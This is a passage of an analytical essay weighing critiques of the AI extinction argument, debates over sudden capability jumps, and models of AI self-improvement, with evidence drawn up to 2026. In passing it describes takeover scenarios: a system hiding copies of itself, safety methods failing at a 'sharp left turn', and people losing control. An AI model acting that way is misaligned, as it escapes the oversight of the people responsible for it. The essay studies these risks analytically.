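They reject most of this. Investment in generative AI did rise almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they find no evidence that talk of extinction caused the increase. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation and could also account for the extra worry. They add that more investment could also pay for work on present harms.

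On the second effect, Swoboda and colleagues accept that executives are prominent but point out that academics, politicians and charities also signed the 2023 statement. Executives in other industries, such as tobacco and energy, have long influenced policy, and they usually played risks down. Swoboda and colleagues think existential risk strengthens the case for regulation.

They see little sign of the third effect. When Google's image generator produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures in 2024, its chief executive called them unacceptable and took the feature offline. Whistleblowers at OpenAI alleged that the company had used restrictive agreements to stop staff from warning regulators about safety, which a company trying to frighten people would have little reason to do. They also dispute the fourth effect, noting that California's governor signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed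 one on catastrophic risk, and that President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs.

They argue that the second premise fails because attention is not always zero-sum. Concern about extinction may lead people to think about AI's other risks. They concede that some distraction is possible. For example, removing bias from training data might help with present harms but not existential ones.

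Risto Uuk, one of the seven researchers, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause. The institute has an interest in showing that its campaigns don't displace other causes. That doesn't make the objections wrong, but Swoboda and colleagues set a demanding standard by asking for evidence that talk of extinction caused each effect, while relying on a few anecdotes to show that companies and politicians behave otherwise. Their version of the first premise also asserts all four effects at once, though a critic could make the case with one.

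The third objection is weaker now, because in 2026 the heads of AI companies plainly do talk about catastrophe. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public as Amodei called for a slowdown. This doesn't show that they talk about catastrophe to distract anyone. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that many of these leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that researchers outside the companies are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half saw at least a 10 percent chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. This is good evidence against the idea that companies invented the danger to sell products, though a sincere warning can still distract people.

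### Experiments on public concern

Two political scientists, Hoes and Gilardi (2025), ran the best direct test of distraction in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They conducted three online survey experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. One group in each study read five news headlines and opening lines about existential risks. Others read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ only in topic.

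Participants then rated AI's capability to cause various outcomes. In the second study, they instead rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how great its impact would be. In the third, they rated all three.

Extinction headlines raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The table gives the headlines' effect on ratings of immediate harms, such as bias, misinformation and job losses. The p-value is the chance of seeing an effect at least that large if the headlines had none, adjusted for the many hypotheses tested. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

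| Rating of immediate harms | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, 1 to 5 | +0.18 (p below 0.01) | Not asked | +0.12 (p = 0.22) |
| Capability, 1 to 10 | Not asked | Not asked | +0.14 (p = 0.56) |
| Likelihood, 1 to 10 | Not asked | +0.36 (p = 0.37) | +0.07 (p = 0.71) |
| Impact, 1 to 10 | Not asked | −0.42 (p = 0.051) | +0.11 (p = 0.67) |

The only clear effect on immediate harms is an increase in concern. In the second study, perceived impact fell by 0.42, which points toward distraction but narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. The third study, which had more participants and had each of them rate every statement rather than one of each kind, found no such drop. The earlier result may well have been due to chance, though a small effect is still possible. In all groups, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential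 ones.

The paper's title is a little stronger than these results support. Hoes was more cautious in the University of Zurich's announcement, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

The experiments also leave most of the distraction argument untested. A participant can rate every harm a nine, but a parliament that spends a month on one bill has a month less for the others. Reading five headlines is also very different from years of lobbying and news coverage. The results therefore can't show what lobbyists ask for, what funders pay for or which bills become law.

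Evidence on those questions is thinner. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), a position paper from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, reports that Open Philanthropy has directed $336 million to AI safety research focused on alignment. It also says that Open Philanthropy's fellowship programme placed a fellow with Senator Martin Heinrich, who became one of four senators leading the US Senate's work on AI policy. This shows access to lawmakers, but not that anyone neglected other harms as a result. *Whose Safety?* (2026) argues that concern with catastrophic harms has shaped the safety frameworks that leading AI developers publish. It describes only two exceptions, including Nvidia's framework, which covers "unlawful discrimination at scale". This pattern looks more like distraction, although a company might deal with discrimination in other policies,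 or might have ignored it anyway.

Extinction may not even hold the public's attention very well. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) found that messages about extinction had not produced sustained mobilisation, and that concern rose when messages dealt with jobs, relationships and mental health.

### The argument from human frailty

Some critics accept that AI could play a part in a disaster but expect people to cause it. Richards and colleagues mention the doomsday machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove*, which sets off nuclear bombs under conditions somebody has stored on a tape. The machine isn't intelligent, and the danger comes from people who connect such a device to weapons.

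Swoboda and colleagues call this the argument from human frailty. By frailty they mean the ordinary limits of people and organisations, such as ignorance, carelessness, overconfidence and selfishness. The argument runs:

1. AI can pose an existential risk only where human frailty plays a part.
2. If so, people can reduce the risk by reducing the relevant frailties.
3. Therefore they can reduce existential risk from AI in this way.
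4. There are good reasons to reduce these frailties anyway.
5. If steps 3 and 4 hold, there is little need to spend much on scenarios of superintelligence or AI takeover.

Swoboda and colleagues question step 5. People may have to study the takeover scenarios to know which frailties matter most, and critics would need to show why society can't work on both. They also doubt step 1. Several groups of researchers might each act sensibly, without knowing of one another, and together produce something dangerous. A defender could call the groups' failure to communicate a frailty too. But if every mistake counts as a frailty, the argument reduces to the claim that people could avoid disasters by not making mistakes.

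Another objection, which Yudkowsky and Soares also make, is that humanity may get only one chance to handle a superintelligence correctly. This won't persuade many of these critics, because it assumes the kind of system whose likelihood they dispute. The last and more damaging objection is that people may be unable to overcome their frailties well enough, and the argument gives no reason to think they will. The claim that humanity can intervene at checkpoints along the way has the same gap.

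The argument makes a good case for measures that would be worth having whether or not superintelligence ever arrives. In the 2023 interviews, Richards, Guillaume Lajoie and Dhanya Sridhar suggested that both camps could ask politicians for audits of AI systems, AI whose workings people can interpret, and a ban on lethal autonomous weapons.

### The charge of a suspect ideology

Gebru and Torres made a more sweeping criticism in their 2024 paper, *The TESCREAL Bundle*. TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to use technology to enhance or surpass the human species. Longtermists think today's decisions should depend mainly on their effects on the far future. The other movements share members, money and ideas with these two.

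According to Jaiswal's summary in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2025), Gebru and Torres trace these movements to twentieth-century eugenics, since eugenicists developed early transhumanism. They argue that the same discriminatory attitudes persist, including a preoccupation with IQ. They also link the promise of an AI utopia to the fear of an AI apocalypse, because both make building or controlling artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system able to do almost any mental task) the most important work in the world.

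Torres spent years in the longtermist movement and explained its reasoning in the Truthdig discussion. By one estimate, 10^58 people could live in the accessible universe, while about 1.3 billion live in poverty today. Anyone who trusts such figures and wants to benefit as many people as possible will put future people first. Gebru called the result "a secular religion" that suits billionaires, because their duty under it is to save humanity rather than to stop mistreating their workers. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) records an argument about class from some ethicists, that elites worry about extinction because AI is unlikely to harm them unless it harms everyone else first.

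The catastrophe argument's premises could be true despite its disreputable history, and Carlsmith's argument doesn't depend on there being 10^58 future people. But the history matters where outsiders have to trust insiders' judgement. Nobody can check Carlsmith's 40 percent estimate for the difficulty of building safe systems by looking it up, so it is reasonable to ask what sort of community produced such estimates and whom it left out.

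The label is also very broad. Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, asks whether it tells us anything. Torres acknowledges that the movement contains both accelerationists, who want AI quickly, and "doomers" such as Yudkowsky, and says they differ mainly over how likely AGI is to kill everybody. The catastrophe argument is entirely about that likelihood. Alexander's evidence that leaders held their fears before founding companies counts against the view that the fears are a sales pitch, but it fits Gebru and Torres's account, in which the belief is sincere and came first. The survey he cites is harder for Gebru and Torres to explain, because it suggests that the worry has spread well beyond the movements they describe. Gebru attributes this to deep learning researchers mixing with those movements at companies such as DeepMind and OpenAI.

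Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument that doesn't depend on anyone's ideology. They argue that engineers can test a system with a defined purpose but can't design adequate tests for one meant to do everything. They conclude that AGI is inherently unsafe and that developers should build well-defined tools instead. Yudkowsky and Soares reach a similar recommendation by another route. On this point, the critics mainly disagree with companies that promise to build AGI safely.

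### Who has to prove what

Someone who holds these views has reason not to debate discontinuity or instrumental convergence at all. Loi and colleagues object to treating AGI as inevitable, because this turns a choice about what to build into a fixed condition that every other policy must work around. A critic who argues about how a superintelligence would behave has already accepted that premise. The debate also favours people who have spent years on it, which is Kak's complaint about who counts as an expert. Gebru resents the effort involved, saying of longtermism that "now we're wasting our time trying to get rid of it."

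These critics think believers should have to establish the danger before it takes attention from harms that are already well documented. Loi and colleagues, like Richards, distrust multiplying a small probability by an enormous loss. They add that the probabilities are personal judgements, because they come from polls of experts about an unprecedented event. Richards compared such polls to asking palaeontologists for the probable colour of an extinct dinosaur, which would produce answers that look scientific even though the experts don't know.

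In *Big bang, low bar*, his reply to the *Nature* editorial, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) argues that the burden of proof falls on those who dismiss the risk. He cites a rule from risk management that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. His example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers' warnings about the cold. NASA's management aimed for a catastrophic failure in at most one launch in 100,000, while its engineers put the risk nearer one in 100. As a crude upper limit for AI, Price suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in 10 million flights. He doubts that *Nature*'s editors had the expertise to be that confident, and calls their dismissiveness "little short of reckless".

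This is a good reply to anyone who wants to drop the subject. If the experts' estimates are worthless, as Richards suggests, the true probability is unknown, so critics can't assume it is below one in 10 million. Price recognises that the rule could forbid almost anything if people took every tiny probability seriously, but the probabilities that experts give for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

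Price's rule makes it easier for every possible disaster to merit attention, including the ones critics fear, so it does less to show that extinction should come first. Loi and colleagues describe a path from human rights violations to the erosion of democracy, then to a failure of cooperation, and then to a society that can't deal with existential threats. They consider this about as plausible a route to collapse as misaligned AI, so by Price's rule it deserves attention too. Price wants a community that works on short-term and long-term risks together.

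### Whether the argument should govern policy

Whether the catastrophe argument is sound is a separate question from whether it should govern policy. The distraction argument and the history of eugenics have little bearing on the first question. The critics who raise them don't address the catastrophe argument's premises, which weakens their case on the first question but much less on the second.

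Objections about who holds power are strongest on the second question because they don't require the danger to be small. Karpf is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine, but he asks why the head of a company that is winning the AI race should help decide how the industry regulates itself. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist* objects to giving private companies such power, whether or not AI causes extinction. This objection gets stronger if the catastrophe argument is sound, because the decisions then matter more. *Democratising Risk* asks researchers who study existential risk to state their moral assumptions openly and make their judgements more democratic. Believers could do both without changing any of their estimates.

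People can accept that AI is dangerous without accepting AI companies' proposals. In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, Futrelle (2026) told readers of the left-wing magazine *The Nation* to be afraid and called for aggressive regulation.

Objections about priorities are more closely tied to the first question. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), which Narayanan co-wrote, argues that a global priority has to be urgent as well as important. It says that if the signatories of the extinction statement thought current systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the executives among them should shut down their data centres. Believers can answer that the danger lies in later systems and that preparation takes time. How much preparation is justified depends on how likely and how near the danger is, and critics can't settle that without examining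 the premises. Richards accepted this in 2023, when he compared the evidence on AI to climate science in the 1970s and said he would make AI safety a priority if the evidence came to resemble climate science at the turn of the millennium.

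## Whether AI capability will jump suddenly

The classic argument's second premise, that one system may leap far ahead, also supports its fifth, that people will fail to stop it. Gradual progress would produce the small early failures that Shah expects people to learn from, and would give companies and governments time to respond. The leading system would also have rivals nearly as capable, which people could use to check its work or defend against it. A large jump would remove these protections, because the first system to reveal the problem might already be too strong to correct.

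Bostrom's book defines a fast take-off as lasting minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries, according to AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. Insiders have argued about which to expect since at least 2008.

### Many small gains or one insight

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in person in 2011, after their 2008 exchange. The collected posts, transcript and summaries run to more than 700 pages. Yudkowsky thought a single AI project was likely to go from modest abilities to far surpassing everyone else within weeks or even hours. Hanson thought AI would arrive more the way farming and industry did. In Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander illustrates this view with gears leading to steam engines and steam engines to railways, as many people invent many things over decades or centuries.

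Hanson thought AI might make the world economy grow fast enough to double in weeks or months. But he expected the whole economy to speed up together, because teams sell their advances or see others copy them, and each team makes only a small share of the advances it depends on.

Yudkowsky and Hanson also disagreed about what makes a mind capable. Yudkowsky emphasised its architecture, or general design, where one insight might make an enormous difference, while Hanson emphasised its content, a vast store of knowledge and specialised methods that nobody can acquire all at once. In *Debating Yudkowsky*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson wrote that most AI researchers collect and implement small insights, and that a small community's focus on architecture hardly shows that architecture gives huge gains.

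Yudkowsky's main evidence was the human species. Chimpanzees share about 95 percent of our DNA but have built nothing like a civilisation. In a passage quoted in *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, he says this "lightly suggests a critical threshold" in general intelligence, and compares a mind just short of it to a machine that lacks only its last gear. This argument doesn't depend on AI improving itself, which Yudkowsky considered another, bigger reason to expect a jump. Hanson answered that science began without any change in the brain, once enough people were in contact, and that people had probably tried something similar many times before on too small a scale.

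Later events have not consistently favoured either man. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* compares their predictions with what happened, using only this one collection of texts to limit cherry-picking. Hanson expected scientists to copy human brains into computers before anyone built AI from scratch. He also spoke well of Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand. Both ideas look poor now that general learning methods have overtaken other approaches. Yudkowsky counts AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players in 2016 and 2017, as evidence for fast gains, but admits that it improved faster than even he had expected.

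Hanson's emphasis on content has done better. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small language models using combinations of each year's public data and published training recipe from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of 12, while better recipes, which include architecture, cut it by a factor of 3.7. The models were small and the tests fairly easy, so the ratio may differ for the largest systems.

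### How often technology has jumped

The human species is a single case. AI Impacts looked for other sudden jumps by studying 37 technological trends, including the length of bridges and the power of explosives. The researchers extended each earlier trend and calculated how many years of ordinary progress a new record equalled. If a record had been rising by one metre a year and then rose by 120 metres at once, the jump would equal about 120 years of progress.

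Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reported ten events that were each clearly worth more than a century of earlier progress, and another five clearly worth between ten and a hundred years. The ten include the first nuclear weapons and the George Washington Bridge in New York, which nearly doubled the record span in 1931. If less clear-cut cases are included, there are 68 jumps of more than ten years across 17 trends.

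Large jumps are therefore uncommon, but not rare enough to rule one out for AI. The sample probably overstates how common they are, because AI Impacts offered bounties for suggested examples. A jump on one measure can also matter very little beyond that measure, as the bridge shows.

One insider argued in a discussion of these cases that jumps are less likely where many people are already trying to improve a measure, because they will have found the easy gains. Companies now spend so much money on AI that this is a good reason to expect fewer jumps there than in bridge building. Another insider replied that crude cars existed for years with little effect, then became good enough and replaced horses. Steady progress in quality can suddenly change what people use, and a historian who looks only at quality will miss the change.

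### Slightly worse versions come first

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) gave a general reason to expect AI to advance in small steps. A slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build a slightly worse version of a world-changing AI first. That version would already transform the economy and military power. He guessed that it would take years to get from AI that could make the economy grow by 50 percent a year to AI that could double it in a year.

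Christiano also proposed calling a take-off slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 percent a year, while the world economy now grows at about 3 percent, so even a slow take-off would be unlike anything in living memory. Christiano therefore said that a slow take-off means AI has a larger impact, sooner. In a 2021 response to the essay, Yudkowsky called this phrasing disingenuous because people who expect a slow take-off usually expect the large effects to be further from today.

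AI Impacts searched economic history for periods when output doubled without an earlier doubling over a span four times as long. It found them only in the distant past, including between 10,000 and 4,000 BC. Estimates of output that far back are very rough, but on this evidence growth has usually sped up gradually. The economist Michael Kremer explained this long acceleration as a feedback loop: more people have more ideas, and better ideas let them feed more people. Garfinkel told Lempel and colleagues that he had spent a couple of weeks checking this explanation against newer archaeological data, and that many economic historians doubt it. If Kremer is right, growth can become very fast without a sudden jump.

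Christiano also responded to the chimpanzee comparison. He argued that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so their lack of both is weak evidence about how these abilities grow when people work to improve them. AI companies want useful systems at every stage, so he expected them to find the intermediate levels of ability that evolution skipped.

The test's weakness is that it measures adoption as well as capability. If superintelligence follows soon after the first very useful systems, those systems won't have time to spread through the economy and double its output. The world would then fail Christiano's test even if capability had risen smoothly. One insider has argued that most of the danger comes from cases where people lose control before economic growth changes at all. This could happen if a company kept its best models for its own research.

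### A brain in a box

In his 2020 interview, Garfinkel criticised the classic argument for imagining a world much like ours into which somebody introduces a "brain in a box", a single system far more capable than anything people have dealt with before. He finds it more plausible that AI will become good at different tasks at different times. By the time one system could do everything, people would have lived for years with systems that could do most things, and would have seen real examples of the problems that worry Bostrom.

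People have made some good use of such time before. Howie Lempel, who conducted the interview, said that scientists met in the 1970s to write ethical codes for genetic engineering before the technology had large effects. Some of those norms have lasted, though Lempel added that parts are now outdated and fail to cover some dangerous experiments. Early warning gives people time to prepare, but they still have to use it and keep their rules up to date.

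The organiser of a reading group responded in 80 minutes of recorded talks that several of the arguments Garfinkel criticises appear neither in *Superintelligence* nor in the Hanson debate. Another reader thought the classic arguments were sound in the abstract but that people had applied them too literally. Both replies defend what Bostrom and Yudkowsky wrote, but a critic of the "brain in the box" scenario can accept them because neither gives a reason to expect it.

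### Whether human evolution is a precedent

Soares has used the phrase "sharp left turn" for a moment when an AI's abilities suddenly become general while the methods that kept it safe stop working. People who expect one often cite the rise of humans as evidence. In a prize-winning contest entry, *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) argues that this rise had a cause that AI development lacks.

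In most species, Pope says, whatever an animal learns dies with it, and only genes pass to the next generation. If a brain adjusts itself twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion adjustments over a 20-year generation, while evolution takes one step. Human culture allowed some of this learning to survive. Even if people hand on only one part in 10,000 of what they learn, Pope estimates that culture advances about 100,000 times faster than evolution. Human abilities increased suddenly because our ancestors began passing on much more of what they learned, even if their brains were improving smoothly.

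AI companies put most of their computing power into training one large model. They don't train a model for a billion steps, then delete it and keep only a slight change to its design, so a new method has no billion-fold waste to recover. Pope compares drawing lessons about AI from evolution to drawing lessons about cars from a carmaker that used landmines as hubcaps. Its cars exploded because of the landmines, which is no evidence that other companies' cars will explode.

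*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that this standard would rule out most historical comparisons, since few past mechanisms apply directly to AI. Comparisons with bridges, for example, would certainly be ruled out. Another insider disputed Pope's account of evolutionary history. Songbirds and chimpanzees also learn from their elders, so passing on knowledge can't by itself explain why only humans advanced so rapidly. Perhaps human brains passed a threshold that allowed culture to build on itself, which would be a smaller version of the threshold Yudkowsky described.

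Pope's argument still weakens the evolutionary case a good deal, because it explains most of the speed of humans' rise without any sudden improvement in individual minds. Pope acknowledges that a fast take-off could happen if AI systems contribute to AI research or seek out training data that gives them new abilities. He expects either to be less abrupt than the rise of humans and easier to study in advance.

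### What gradual progress leaves standing

Many insiders who doubt that AI capability will jump suddenly still fear a catastrophe. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* describes them as having lost confidence in one kind of take-off while keeping their basic assumptions. In Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander illustrates how continuous change can still be dangerous with the face of Mount Everest, which nobody would want to ski down even though every point is only slightly higher or lower than the points a millimetre away.

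*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) models how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20 percent of mental work, weighted by economic value, to being able to automate all of it. It estimates about three years, with AI well beyond human level within another year. AI capability doesn't jump suddenly in this model, but it could still outpace regulation, since the European Union took more than three years to bring its AI Act from proposal into force.

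Small gains in ability can also have large effects when they cross a threshold. Suppose an AI system does nine hours of a ten-hour job almost instantly and a person needs an hour for the rest. The job goes about ten times faster, but it can't go faster than the person. If the system then learns the last part, the person is no longer needed and only the system's own speed limits the job. Similarly, a gain that looks minor on a test could be the difference between a system that fails to hide copies of itself and one that succeeds.

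Only the classic argument depends on a sudden jump in capability, so gradual progress wouldn't refute the other versions. It would weaken Carlsmith's argument somewhat, because people would have practised on weaker systems and would have other AI to help them. How much someone who accepts his argument should lower their estimate of the risk depends on whether weak systems fail in ways that resemble the failures of strong ones, and on whether anyone acts on those early failures. Gradual progress would hardly affect Christiano's first scenario or Nielsen's argument.

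### The record to late 2026

AI progress has sped up, by most measures. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tracks the "time horizon", which is how long a task would take a human if a model can complete it about half the time. This horizon used to double roughly every seven months. *METR Time Horizons* reports that for newer models it doubled about every three and a half months, which raises yearly growth from about 3.3-fold to about 10-fold. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on an index combining many tests grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), also from Epoch AI, compared several possible curves for four measures and found strong evidence of acceleration in three, driven by reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

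Pretraining loss at OpenAI has recently begun to fall much faster. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict a huge body of text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), gives the loss for 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, all measured on the same sample of the company's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis by Cotra and Denain (2026), fits two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give anything from four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

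At the new rate, the loss falls by about 0.117 in nine months, which would have taken a little over five years on the old trend. That is remarkable progress, but AI Impacts requires ten years' worth for even a moderate discontinuity, and this progress was spread over a series of models.

The old trend was also unusually flat. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. A pseudonymous LessWrong writer, gw (2026), argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years and then applied two years of ordinary research at once. On that account, much of the acceleration is catching up. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the curve's shape may be an artefact of the measurement, which Mowshowitz doubts. Anthropic's chief science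 officer, Kaplan (2026), published the company's loss in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. It also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but Techkoll reports that METR finds the change less clear there.

Models with the same loss can differ in capability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards successful answers. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov) estimates that among freely downloadable reasoning models, capability at a given loss still rises about half as fast as the capability of the best ones overall. METR's researchers found no break in the general capability indices matching the 2026 break in loss. They suggest that models also differ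 in how well they use extra text to reason, so scores can rise while loss stays flat.

Faster progress amounts to the jump in the classic argument only if it puts one system far ahead of all the others. So far the acceleration has moved from company to company. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of LessWrong notes, argues that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024 and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Anthropic then caught up. If each speed-up were feeding the next, one might expect a company to double its speed twice, but neither did. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has accelerated 1.9-fold since October 2025. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR thought AI had probably caused much of the gain but had no decisive evidence.

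The record therefore supports Hanson and Christiano against a sudden leap by one project, at least up to the present level of capability. It offers more support for Yudkowsky's view of thresholds. When OpenAI published its curve, he remarked that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. If gw's reading of the chart is right, a model near the bottom of that curve probably solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow. People could have extended the curve without knowing that this would come next. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in another METR analysis, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that capabilities are also getting harder to measure, so people might notice a dangerous threshold only after a model had crossed it.

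### Outside critics who raised the objection

Outside critics have raised this objection. An economist writing for Econlib sided with Hanson when the debate came out as a book, saying that any superintelligence would arrive gradually and in many places, with no dramatic advantage for whoever came first. But he was surprised that Hanson took superintelligence seriously at all, and gave reasons for dismissing it. He used the objection about gradual arrival as a fallback and did little to develop it.

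Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that AI will spread slowly is a related and much more developed objection, but it bears less on whether capability itself could jump inside a company. Most of the work on that question came from insiders. In 2026 Narayanan made an exception for a discontinuity, so his view now depends on that question too.

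## Whether AI can rapidly improve itself

An intelligence explosion could happen through ordinary improvements, without a sudden jump, if they keep coming faster because AI systems make them. The version that most worries insiders needs no new hardware. Chip factories take years to build, but a company can improve its training methods, data and model designs on the machines it already owns. Governments that regulate AI by tracking chips could therefore miss this kind of explosion. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue that software alone might sustain the process, compressing years of progress into months.

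### A model of the feedback

Suppose a company has AI systems that can do everything its human researchers do. Each time its software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many of these AI researchers. But researchers find the easy improvements first, so each doubling takes more work than the last. If the next one takes three times as much work, twice as many researchers need one and a half times as long, and progress slows. If it takes only one and a half times as much work, they finish in three-quarters of the time, and progress speeds up.

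Economists model software progress with a formula adapted from a 1995 growth model by Charles Jones. The percentage growth rate of S is proportional to L^λ · S^(−β), where S is the level of software and L is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers help. It is usually below 1 because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder progress gets as software improves. If β is 1 and the number of researchers stays the same, doubling S halves the growth rate.

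When AI does the research, L grows in proportion to S. Substituting S for L makes the growth rate proportional to S^(λ−β), so growth accelerates if λ is larger than β, or equivalently if r = λ/β exceeds 1. The ratio r measures the returns to self-improvement, and is roughly the number of times software doubles when total research effort doubles once.

Setting β to 1 simplifies the arithmetic. At r = 1.2, each doubling of software multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.2, or about 1.15, so each doubling takes about 0.87 times as long as the one before. The infinite series (1 + 0.87 + 0.76 and so on) adds up to about 7.7 times the length of the first doubling. If the first takes a month, software in the model becomes infinitely good in under eight months. Nobody expects that to happen, because something would stop the process earlier, but the table shows how much could happen before then.

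| r, with β = 1 | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings (a thousandfold gain), if the first takes a month |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.23 times as long | About 30 months |
| 1 | The same | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 0.87 times as long | Just under 6 months |

The value of r determines whether progress accelerates, but not how sharply. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, r is still 1.2, but each doubling takes 93 percent as long as the one before, and all the doublings together take about 15 times as long as the first. Eth and Davidson set λ to 1 instead, so at r = 0.7 they find that each doubling takes 35 percent longer than the one before, not 23 percent.

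Even that slowing process would be fast for a while. In Eth and Davidson's calculation, the first doubling takes a month and the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software would improve about 30-fold in a little under a year, which they compare to the current yearly gain of the best AI systems from software and hardware together. An r below 1 rules out a runaway process, but it still allows a year of rapid progress in systems that can already do the work of AI researchers.

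### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r by comparing past growth in software efficiency with past growth in human research effort. In 2024 Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho of Epoch AI did this for several fields. Eth and Davidson collected their results and added a rough figure for algorithms in general.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 (plausible range 0.8 to 2.4) |
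| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, measured by data needed | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |
| Linear programming, a method of optimisation | 1.1 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

Most of these estimates are above 1, but none measures the right thing. Image recognition is the closest to modern AI, and there the researchers approximated research effort by counting published authors. The chess, logic and linear programming methods mostly don't use deep learning. The figure of 4 comes from dividing a 28 percent yearly improvement in typical algorithms by 7 percent yearly growth in programmers and computer science degrees. Eth and Davidson raise the estimates to allow for improvements that efficiency figures miss, such as better ways of using a trained model, and arrive at a best guess of roughly 1 to 4. Whitfill and Wu (2025) are more cautious about Epoch AI's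 results, which they call imperfect and mixed in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*

The usual objection is that ideas get harder to find. The economist Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors made the best-known case for this in 2020. They found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years took about 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. This is good evidence that β is above zero, but it doesn't show that r is below 1, which is what it would take to stop an explosion. Transistor counts doubled about 21 times in that period, while yearly research effort doubled just over four times, which makes r about 5. Eth and Davidson report similar figures for hardware, about 7 over the long run and 5 for recent AI chips, though they warn that these may be too high because chipmakers also improved through practice and larger factories.

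### Experiments need computing power

All these estimates come from years when computing power was growing quickly. Researchers use computing power to run experiments, so some of the progress attributed to human effort may have come from this growth instead. Eth and Davidson accept this, and with hardware held fixed they lower their guess for r to between about 0.5 and 2, which leaves open whether progress would speed up or slow down.

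Whether AI can rapidly improve itself depends partly on how well thinking can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, careful planning can make up for a shortage of computing power. If it is below 1, researchers and computing power are like cooks and ovens, and extra cooks without extra ovens soon stop producing extra meals. An intelligence explosion would then be possible only if every improvement made the next one easier to find, in which case human researchers could have caused one without help from AI. Whitfill and Wu think that is fairly implausible.

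They tried to estimate σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that decade, so they examined how far the companies shifted towards it. This gave σ = 2.58, meaning that labour can easily replace computing power. Then they counted experiments instead of raw computing power. An experiment near the size of the best current model costs more as models grow, and by this measure the cost of experiments rose faster than researchers' pay. This gave σ = −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra thinking is useless without extra experiments.

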